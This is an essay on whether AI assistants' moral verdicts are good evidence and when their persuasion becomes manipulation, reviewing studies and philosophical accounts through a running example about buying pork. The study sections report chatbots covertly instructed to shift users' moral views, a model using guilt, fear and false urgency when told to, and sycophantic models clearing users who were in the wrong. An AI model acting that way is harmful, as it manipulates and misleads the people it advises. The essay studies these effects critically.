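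A group led by Julia Haas of Google DeepMind published a roadmap for such tests in Nature in 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, explained it to his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026). The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model may perform well on familiar dilemmas because its training data included them and commentary on them. The group therefore recommends new dilemmas, designed so that a model relying on resemblance to old ones would get them wrong. It also recommends varying both details that can matter morally, such as whether a husband is lying to his wife to keep a party secret, and details that don't, such as whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday.

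We could test Ana's assistant this way. If it condemns pork because of the suffering, its verdict should change if we say the pigs lived comfortably in a farmyard, but not if we change the farmer's name. The test would show what the verdict depends on, but not whether suffering of that kind makes buying pork wrong. The roadmap leaves room for different answers to that question, since it treats some standards as likely to vary between cultures.

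Competence matters even if Ana only wants evidence. A thermometer gives good evidence of the temperature without understanding anything, but we can check it against other thermometers and against boiling water. We have no such check for an assistant's moral verdicts, so knowing how it arrives at them is one of the few ways to judge whether they are likely to be true. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

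### How far the assistant's verdict should move Ana

Even without measured error rates, we can work out how particular faults weaken the evidence. Suppose that the assistant, left to itself, would condemn 80% of wrong acts and 40% of permissible ones, as Ana's friend does. Its condemnation of an act then has a likelihood ratio of 2, like the friend's, and should raise Ana's credence that the act is wrong from 30% to 46%.

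Now suppose the assistant's developer wants it to discourage meat-eating, and there is an even chance that this policy determined the answer. The assistant would then condemn eating pork with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it were wrong and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it were permissible, so the ratio falls to about 1.29. If the policy always determines the answer, the ratio is 1, and Ana has learned only what the policy is.

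| Who tells Ana that eating pork is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that judges as her friend does | 2 | 46% |
| The same assistant, with an even chance that a policy against meat settled the answer | 1.29 | 36% |
| The same assistant, with an even chance that a policy of approving meat would have settled the answer | 2 | 46% |
| An assistant that always follows a policy against meat | 1 | 30% |

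In the third row, a policy of approving meat makes the assistant condemn pork half as often, whether or not eating pork is wrong. If the assistant condemns pork anyway, the policy did not settle the answer, and the verdict is as strong evidence as it would be without the policy. The same reasoning applies to the bias towards "no". If Ana asks whether eating pork is wrong and a model with that bias answers yes, she can take the answer more seriously than if she had asked whether it is permissible and the model had answered no.

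A developer's policy may rest on careful moral thought. In that case the verdict is some evidence about pork, but only as good as the developer's judgement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained an early program, MedEthEx, by judging sample cases, and that the program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, its users got an approximation of one person's opinion. Modern assistants draw on many more people, but their developers still choose which answers to reward. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares two versions of ChatGPT and reports that the newer one gave more utilitarian advice on two famous dilemmas. The newer version may have reasoned better, or its training may have changed, and users could not tell which from the advice.

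Ana might consult a second assistant from another company. If the two judged independently, their agreement would raise her credence from 46% to 63%, as with two independent friends. But developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, and both Kasat's team and Cheung's found the same tendencies in models from different companies. Suppose there is a four-in-five chance that the second model shares whatever led the first to its verdict. The chance that it agrees is then 96% if the first was right and 88% if the first was wrong, so its agreement raises her credence only to 48%. Agreement still helps to rule out a random error by one model, but it does little to rule out an error that both learned from the same text.

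### Authorities, advisers and questioners

These calculations treat the assistant's word as one piece of evidence among others, but some philosophers think a genuine authority deserves more. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons. Jennifer Lackey objected that someone who had set their own reasons aside could not recognise when an authority said something outrageous. She preferred to treat experts as advisers whose opinions we weigh. Her view suits AI systems better at present, because Ana can't establish that the assistant judges moral questions better than she does, and someone needs to notice if it contradicts itself when she rephrases a question. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine can have it.

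Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed an artificial moral adviser that largely avoids the question of moral truth. The user supplies the principles, and the adviser gathers the facts and identifies the option that fits them best. If Ana tells it that she will not cause serious suffering for a small pleasure, it can find out how the farm keeps its sows and tell her that buying this pork would break her rule. People can check such a verdict because it depends only on the user's principles, the facts and the reasoning connecting them.

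Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that such an adviser risks becoming an echo chamber. If Ana's principles give no weight to animals, the adviser will help her buy pork with a clear conscience. Giubilini and Savulescu would rule out some principles, such as maximising the suffering of others. But the designer then has to decide which principles are unacceptable, and the design was meant to leave moral judgements of that sort to the user.

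Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers designed a Socratic assistant, which supports the user's deliberation by asking questions and offering considerations. It might ask Ana whether she would keep a dog in a stall, and if not, what she thinks the difference is. Galatolo and colleagues prefer this approach but complain that Lara and Deckers never specify how the assistant should reason. When they tested freely available models on the kinds of reasoning they thought it would need, the models did worst at abduction, which is inferring the most plausible account of a case when no conclusion strictly follows. A Socratic assistant also has to choose which questions to ask and in what order, and order affects people's moral judgements.

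Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain why the machine can be less reliable under the Socratic design. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, her knowledge depends on his being trustworthy, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself and his trustworthiness no longer matters. They call this second way of learning inspiration, and they think designers should build moral advisers as "inspiration and not authority machines". Even a speaker who doesn't know what he is talking about can inspire someone. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her paper, and she checks and finds that she has.

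Landes and colleagues are mainly concerned with making people morally better, by which they mean better motivated. They worry that people who take verdicts from a machine will lose the skill of judging for themselves, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. But their distinction also matters for evidence. An assistant whose verdict about pork is almost no evidence could still give Ana an excellent argument, and she could assess its principle without knowing how often the assistant is right.

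This works only as far as Ana's patience and ability allow. Someone who has to decide quickly, or who knows that she reasons badly about a subject, may do better to rely on an adviser with a good record, if she can find one. And if the argument includes a factual claim, such as how long sows spend in confinement, Ana can't check it by reasoning alone. She has to look it up or take the assistant's word for it.

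## Do users weigh an AI's moral reasons or defer to its verdict?

A good argument from an assistant lets Ana judge for herself only if she weighs it. If she skims it and adopts its conclusion, she is relying on the assistant's judgement. Researchers can test which people do by separately varying the reasons given and how trustworthy the adviser is. People who weigh reasons should find advice less convincing when the reasons are removed. Those who defer should respond more to an adviser they have grounds to trust.

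### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with British participants. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai had earlier argued that AI advisers should inspire people rather than act as authorities. The experiments used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

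In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants thought it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

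In the second experiment, 490 people got direct evidence of the adviser's quality. After answering a dilemma, they tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. When someone asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants then read advice on their original dilemma and answered it again. Selfish advice moved their answers about 18 points, whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance.

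So far, people seemed to be responding to the reasons and ignoring the source. To check this, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people the useful version of AdviceAI, followed by selfish advice. Some of the advice gave good reasons, such as what one could do with the extra money, some gave only a recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, and the rest gave absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The bare recommendation moved answers 7 points towards the selfish option. Judging by the averages, good reasons moved them about 10 points the same way, which was not significantly more. Absurd reasons moved answers 7 points in the opposite direction, a result the researchers had not predicted and treat cautiously. The kind of justification accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how far answers moved (partial η² = 0.10), nearly all of it due to the absurd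 reasons.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice case by case. They check that it seems good enough and then follow it, as a programmer might run AI-written code that doesn't look broken. People's own accounts of how the reasons affected them were unreliable. Those who read the good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers had not moved detectably further.

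People may weigh an adviser's reasons when they distrust it and accept its bare recommendations when they trust it. That would also explain both results, and it would be a fairly sensible policy. The experiments can't rule it out, because no group received a bare recommendation from an adviser that had proved useless. The useless AdviceAI still gave reasons for its final advice, and the adviser that gave none had always been useful before.

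The good reasons may also have added little because participants could think of them on their own. The main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, and the advice without reasons mentioned both prices. That advice could have prompted people to reconsider the reason, which would not be deference. The reasons were not very strong either. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice 79. So these results may not apply to someone like Ana, who has never thought about where her pork comes from and could learn something from a good argument.

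### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

A larger experiment had a similar result with a harder question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers removed the argument from half of the versions and attributed half of the versions to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who later correctly identified both the advisor and the advice. The table shows how many thought it right to push.

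| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser: don't push | 18% | 19% |

Opposite advice produced gaps of 43 to 59 percentage points, while removing the argument made no significant difference in any row. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find such dilemmas distressing and welcome any way out. In the published version, *Justification optional*, they say more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

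They also suspect that people who followed ChatGPT's advice, knowing it had little moral authority, justified their choice afterwards by telling themselves that its argument was good. Among participants who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6).

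But this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Someone who found the argument weak might still have followed a moral adviser out of respect, but would have had less reason to follow ChatGPT. Those who followed ChatGPT would then include more people who had liked the argument from the start. Consistent with this, the gap in plausibility was smaller among all participants (3.95 against 3.76). The experiment is also limited in the same way as the laptop case, because people can see that five lives are more than one without an argument.

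*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that AI counterarguments led 32% of participants to reverse their judgement about diverting a trolley and 37% to reverse theirs about pushing someone in front of it. These participants may have weighed the counterargument, or they may have changed their judgement only because the AI disagreed with them.

People can be influenced by an AI adviser without saying they trust it. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. They moved more when the advice was deontological (based on rules and duties) than when it was utilitarian. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett had already found distrust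 of utilitarian advisers in four studies with 2,604 participants.

Reasons seem to matter more when people choose whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on each of eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser appealed to the values a participant ranked higher but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help the children. Participants picked this adviser 40% of the time, more often than either the one that matched both their values and their likely decision or the one that matched only the decision. They may have wanted to hear an unfamiliar case made in terms they cared about. But Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed the advice, so people could still choose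 an adviser for its reasons and then defer to its verdict.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In other experiments, researchers told a chatbot which way to push people's views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Each rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). For four of the acts, they then spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that was trying to change their rating without telling them so. For the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

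| Conversation | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion. Someone who gives an unusually high rating may be in a bad mood that day, and will probably give a lower one next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a simple model, if *r* is the correlation between people's first and second ratings:

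*expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)*

Suppose the average is 6 and *r* is 0.8. People who first gave 7.5 would average 7.2 the second time, and people who first gave 3.2 would average about 3.8. That would account for more than half of the immediate shift towards leniency and a little under half of the shift towards strictness. The average for the unrelated chats cannot rule this out, because falls in the high ratings would cancel rises in the low ones.

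Teng and colleagues therefore split the acts in the unrelated chats into those people had rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, whereas the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. The difference was clear for the stricter shift (p = 0.008) and only just significant for the lenient one (p = 0.045). So regression to the mean probably does not explain the immediate effect.

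The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the follow-up two weeks later, people's high ratings had also fallen significantly for acts they had never discussed with the chatbot. Teng and colleagues found that the lenient shift did not reverse between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, but this doesn't show that ratings of the discussed acts had fallen further from their initial level than ratings of the undiscussed ones. Participants also spent five minutes thinking about an act only when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A discussion with no hidden aim might have moderated their ratings too.

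Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, largely avoided the problem of regression. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from overall consequences, and randomly assigned 124 people to one or the other. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with their chatbot and judged whether a harmful act was appropriate in each. They also judged the same dilemmas alone a week before and two weeks after the discussion.

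Ten of the dilemmas describe a harm that brings a greater benefit, and ten describe one that does not. The standard method for scoring them takes the share of harms a person rejects when there is no greater benefit (*R₁*) and when there is one (*R₂*), and calculates two scores:

*utilitarian score U = R₁ − R₂*
*deontological score D = R₂ / (1 − U)*

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that bring no greater benefit and five of the ten that do has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of about 0.83. Someone who cares about consequences but also finds it hard to approve of harming anyone would score high on both.

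Each chatbot raised the score that matched its instructions. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores. After two weeks, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Since the groups started out alike, regression to the mean should have affected both similarly. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, but the two-week gaps are much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong experiment provides.

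Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, some of whom talked to no chatbot. Those who did talk to one again shifted in the direction of its instructions. Participants then gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. The researchers estimated that talking to the rule-based chatbot reduced support for the policies by strengthening people's deontological leanings. This estimate is less secure than the shifts themselves because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign the leanings. People with strong deontological leanings may have opposed the policies for other reasons.

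### Agreeable advice

A chatbot can also affect people's moral judgements by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice online. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than those people did. When Reddit users had judged that someone was in the wrong, the models cleared that person in 51% of cases on average.

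Cheng and colleagues (Science, 2026) then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version, which readily took their side, rated themselves as 25% more in the right than those who talked to a version that did not. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, yet they rated the advice as 9% better. The sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might have changed their minds.

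Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object to using Reddit users as the human comparison because they are unusually argumentative. This weakens the claim that AI models are more sycophantic than people, but not the results of the conversation experiment, which compared two chatbots. Maier and colleagues still found that GPT-5.5 affirmed people's plans more often than ordinary human advisers did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%.

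Their study also measured a decision about real money. The 572 participants included human advisers and people who decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The deciders gave an average of £25.80 after discussing it with GPT-5.5, £28.30 after discussing it with another participant, and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be chance. Participants rated the model much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but this did not lead them to give a different amount.

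The model may have had little effect because it adapted to its users. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers had not instructed it to push people in a particular direction, whereas Teng's and Lyu's teams had instructed their models to do so.

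AI-written text can have some effect on giving even when readers aren't deferring to an AI. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short appeals for six cancer charities and let them share out a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the average GPT-4.5 appeal received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human appeal 12.7%. In the second, with 642 people, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Readers did not know who had written each appeal, so they could not have been deferring to an AI. However, the amounts were tiny, and none of the human writers was a professional fundraiser.

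### What successful persuasion is evidence of

Longer arguments with more factual claims can mislead people as well as inform them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Moral questions may differ from political ones, but if a developer rewarded Ana's assistant for turning people against pork, it might learn to tell her more about sows and get more of it wrong.

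In several of these experiments, AI advice moved people in opposite directions on the same question. The two answers cannot both be right, so an AI system's success in persuading people is not in itself evidence for its conclusion. Suppose Ana's credence that eating pork is wrong is 30%, and a chatbot argues that it is wrong because a developer picked that side without regard to the truth. If the chatbot persuades her 60% of the time whether or not its conclusion is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its success should leave her credence at 30%. If it succeeds 60% of the time with true conclusions and 40% with false ones, the ratio is 1.5, and her credence should rise to 39%. Nobody has measured this difference for moral arguments, because researchers would have to know which conclusions were true.

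People could still have weighed what they heard, even though their views shifted in opposite directions. In most of these experiments, each person heard only one side before answering, and a juror who hears only the prosecution should lean towards conviction. Ana could ask her assistant for the strongest case on each side and check the factual claims in both. If she then found the argument against pork better, she would have a reason to accept it that did not depend on how persuasive the assistant was.

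## When does an AI's ethical argument inform a user, and when does it manipulate?

Even if Ana finds the argument against pork better than its rival, someone might object that moral arguments aren't meant to inform anyone. Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), held that people use moral language mainly to influence one another. Earlier theories treated moral judgements as descriptions, and he compared the difference between those theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. On his view, someone who tells a man that he oughtn't to steal is trying to make him disapprove of stealing, not just to let him know that other people do.

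### Is every moral argument an attempt to steer?

Stevenson models moral disagreement on a couple choosing between the cinema and a symphony. They may agree on all the facts, but each wants to change what the other wants. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest", and later "disagreement in attitude". Each can give reasons, such as Greta Garbo being in the film or Toscanini conducting the symphony, and a reason works if it tells the other about something they would like.

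Sometimes more facts won't settle a disagreement. Two people might know everything a public dole would do and still disagree about it because one is sympathetic and the other is cold. The sympathetic one can then change the other's mind only by describing the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to share the feeling. Stevenson called this method persuasive, "not empirical or rational", but saw no reason to scorn it, because he thought people's personalities grow only through such contact with others.

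Stevenson also thought that moral statements influence people less consciously than commands do. If Ana's friend told her to stop wanting pork, she would notice that the friend was trying to change her, whereas "Eating pork is wrong" draws her attention to the pork. This kind of influence is close to what later writers call manipulation. But he added that a moral statement usually exerts only enough pressure to start an exchange of reasons, and that the listener can push back.

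R. M. Hare thought that this confused what people do *in* saying something with what they do *by* saying it. Someone told to shut the door can understand and still leave it open, so telling them to do it is different from getting them to do it. According to *Bibliography (Hare)*, he distinguished advice from persuasion similarly in 1951. You can advise a person who remains unmoved, but you haven't persuaded them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, he located the meaning of moral language in telling people what to do, and rejected any theory that reduced moral talk to emotional manipulation. On his view, Ana can understand "buying pork is wrong" as a prescription, ask whether she would accept the same principle for dogs, and reject it.

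Hare's distinction shows that a moral statement need not be an attempt to steer, but a speaker can still make one to get Ana to act. Allan Gibbard accepted that moral statements carry some pressure, and in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* he describes a speaker who makes a moral claim as demanding that listeners accept it. The speaker may be able to back the demand, for instance by asking questions that lead listeners to see the point for themselves, or by appealing to standards they share. A speaker who can do neither may just be browbeating them. If Gibbard is right, trying to influence Ana is not objectionable in itself, and we have to look at how the speaker does it.

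### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and exaggeration as everyday examples of manipulation, and reports that philosophers have not agreed on a definition that covers them all. Three of the proposed definitions are especially useful for judging whether an AI system is manipulating a user.

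*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It affects people's decisions in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, and it exploits weaknesses in how they decide. An assistant that quietly leaves pork out of Ana's menus to change her habits fits this definition, since she cannot object to something she hasn't noticed.

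Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), replies that some manipulation is not hidden. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds that, on the hidden-influence account, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is not manipulating the buyer if the buyer sees through him, so whether he manipulates would depend on how alert the buyer is.

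In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. In 2025 he extended the account to nagging and similar pressure. He thinks such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

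When the influence is a moral argument, this account depends on the question under dispute. Whether guilt about a pork chop suits the situation depends on whether buying pork is wrong. Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by asking only what the influencer considers faulty. On this view, a developer who sincerely thinks pork-eaters should feel guilty would not be manipulating Ana by making her feel guilty. But then Mike would not be manipulating Janice in Barnhill's example either, because he thinks she *should* feel guilty.

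On Klenk's own account, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose a particular method. People manipulate if they aim to make someone do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk calls this indifference and applies it even to systems that have no intentions, such as a video site's recommendation system that selects whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether they have any reason to watch. He also holds that the politician in an example from Moti Gorin manipulates voters, because she gives them sound arguments only after working out that sound arguments will win.

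Klenk's definition of manipulation is so broad that it includes parents distracting a toddler, though he suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. He also acknowledges that his account is hard to apply to generative AI without calling too many systems manipulative.

### Google DeepMind's test

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, draw on several of these ideas in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has open goals and gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They think that an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, and they measure such attempts separately from their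 effects.

Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, and gave it again after either reading a set of cards that favoured one side or talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version of the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while the other had instructions not to deceive participants or invent facts. A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency.

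The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% without that instruction. On policies and investments, talking to either version generally changed people's opinions more than reading the cards did. On supplements, the results were mixed, and people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their original view than people who read the cards. In many comparisons, the manipulative instructions made no significant difference to how much people's opinions changed.

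People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for how many they tested. The model may also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The 8.8% figure depends heavily on the list of tactics. Both versions hid their goal from the people they were talking to, so on the hidden-influence account even replies that used none of the eight tactics are suspect. The list may also count some replies that aren't manipulative. If an assistant makes Ana feel guilty about something that really is wrong, it has not obviously bypassed her reasoning.

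The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion, but calls it contentious because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The report warns that attempts to prevent manipulation could make AI systems less useful for teaching. It adds that developers who train a model to promote users' autonomy must choose between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after more reflection. Desire theorists face the same choice between actual and informed preferences.

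### Five replies to a request for menus

Suppose Ana asks her assistant for a week of dinners and doesn't mention animals. Each of these replies includes the same seven menus, two of them with pork:

1. The assistant sends only the menus.
2. It adds a sentence under the pork dishes about how long sows spend in stalls.
3. It adds a short argument that buying pork is wrong, labels it as an argument, and gives the best counterargument.
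4. It adds descriptions of the worst injuries it can find in reports on pig farms.
5. It adds that buying pork is wrong, and leaves it at that.

The table shows when each reply would count as manipulation.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus only | no, unless the order is meant to steer her | no | no, if the assistant is only doing what she asked |
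| A fact about stalls | only if its purpose is hidden | no, if it is true and typical | only if the assistant chose it purely for its effect |
| Argument and counterargument | no, if the assistant's aim is open | no, if both are fairly put | only if the assistant chose them purely for their effect |
| Harrowing details | yes, if she can't tell that they are selected | yes, if they give her a distorted picture | yes, if the assistant chose them purely for their effect |
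| Confident verdict | no, if the assistant's aim is open | yes, if the confidence is unjustified | yes, if the assistant gave it only because people obey verdicts |

An assistant that sends Ana only the menus could still put the pork dishes last in the hope that she won't read that far. That order can be manipulative even though some dish has to come last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where some jostling is inevitable. That doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

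Ana did not invite any of the additions, but that is not decisive on any of the three accounts. Someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being asked to stop is overbearing but does not seem manipulative, and the third reply could annoy Ana in the same way. However, Marcia Baron describes a vice opposite to manipulativeness, which is failing to offer useful advice or to stop a drunk friend from driving home. If Ana has told the assistant that she never wants to do wrong, even unknowingly, saying nothing about pork comes closer to that vice. If she has not, the assistant could ask in a sentence whether she would like to know how the animals live.

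The fact about stalls is easy to check, but it can still steer Ana if it is the only fact the assistant mentions. She might take it for routine information, like a calorie count, when the assistant included it to put her off the dish. The assistant could avoid this by saying why it included the fact, or by letting her choose which facts to see about every dish.

Another useful test is whether the same method could support the opposite conclusion. An assistant that wanted Ana to buy pork could describe a bankrupt farmer as movingly as an injured sow, and could declare pork permissible as easily as wrong. If a method would have persuaded her either way, its success is weak evidence about whether pork is wrong. Presenting the argument with its counterargument is more reliable, because a bad argument is less likely to persuade her next to a good objection. The assistant could still choose a weak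 objection, so Ana has some reason to look for others herself.

On Klenk's account, Ana cannot tell from the wording alone whether a reply is manipulative. Suppose a developer who wants people to eat less meat tests thousands of replies and finds that presenting the argument with its counterargument reduces pork sales the most. The assistant then sends Ana that reply for that reason alone. The developer resembles Gorin's politician, and Klenk would call this manipulation. But Ana may weigh the argument carefully and learn something from it. Klenk's definition covers what a manipulator does and leaves open what it is to have been manipulated, so her new preference could be well informed even though the developer was manipulating her. She would still have less reason to trust the next reply, since the developer would have sent her a bad argument if it had worked better.

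The flat verdict gives Ana nothing to weigh except the assistant's word. In several experiments, people followed recommendations given without reasons about as readily as those given with reasons, so she may well adopt the verdict. If it sounds more certain than the assistant's evidence allows, it also misleads her about how settled the question is. If the assistant gave its opinion when she asked and said how much thoughtful people disagree, it would avoid misleading her and give her a little more to weigh.

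### When are harrowing details fair?

The fourth reply is the hardest to judge, because the feelings it arouses may be the right ones. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that can work independently of an argument's merits. But the argument against pork is about the sow's suffering, and someone who reads about that suffering without any feeling may not have understood it.

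Philosophers who discuss manipulation mostly accept that appeals to feeling need not be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new. Appeals to the Golden Rule also depend on feeling, since people have to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Stevenson's cold man knew all the consequences of the dole, but he may not have understood what it is like to be poor. If a moving description helped him understand, he learned something, even though Stevenson did not count such persuasion as rational.

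Noggle's standards for emotion and attention help to separate fair appeals from unfair ones. Suppose that two sows in a hundred have open wounds, and the assistant describes those wounds beside every pork dish. Each sentence is true, but Ana will probably think that most sows are wounded. If the assistant described an ordinary day in a stall instead, she might be just as upset, but her distress would fit the facts. Giving only the stall's measurements could also mislead her if she didn't realise from them that the sow cannot turn round.

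The assistant could therefore offer Ana a film of a typical farm, tell her how typical it is, and let her decide whether to watch. This respects her wishes, though the people who most need to see the film may be the least likely to accept. Showing it to them anyway might leave them better informed, but it would override their refusal. Klenk (2025) similarly argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that even benign persuasion is ethically troubling if it bypasses people's reasoning or consent.

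### Developers' rules and European law

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, permits appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It says influence is a warning sign if the model would not be comfortable disclosing it. On contested political and social questions, it tells models to be balanced and, by default, to hold back their own opinions. It also discourages lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance.

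OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 tells models not to steer users to pursue their own agenda. It lists psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible ways of steering. It also says models should describe the significant views on contested questions fairly, but say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

Both documents count against giving the harrowing details, and against volunteering a verdict on pork if the question is contested. They favour something like the third reply if Ana asks about the ethics of her dinner, but if she doesn't ask, Anthropic's rule against lecturing counts against that reply. Neither company can apply its rules without deciding which moral questions are open. Someone who thinks factory farming is one of the great wrongs of our time will say that a balanced answer misleads Ana, as a balanced answer about slavery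 would, while someone who thinks it is permissible may find even the sentence about stalls slanted.

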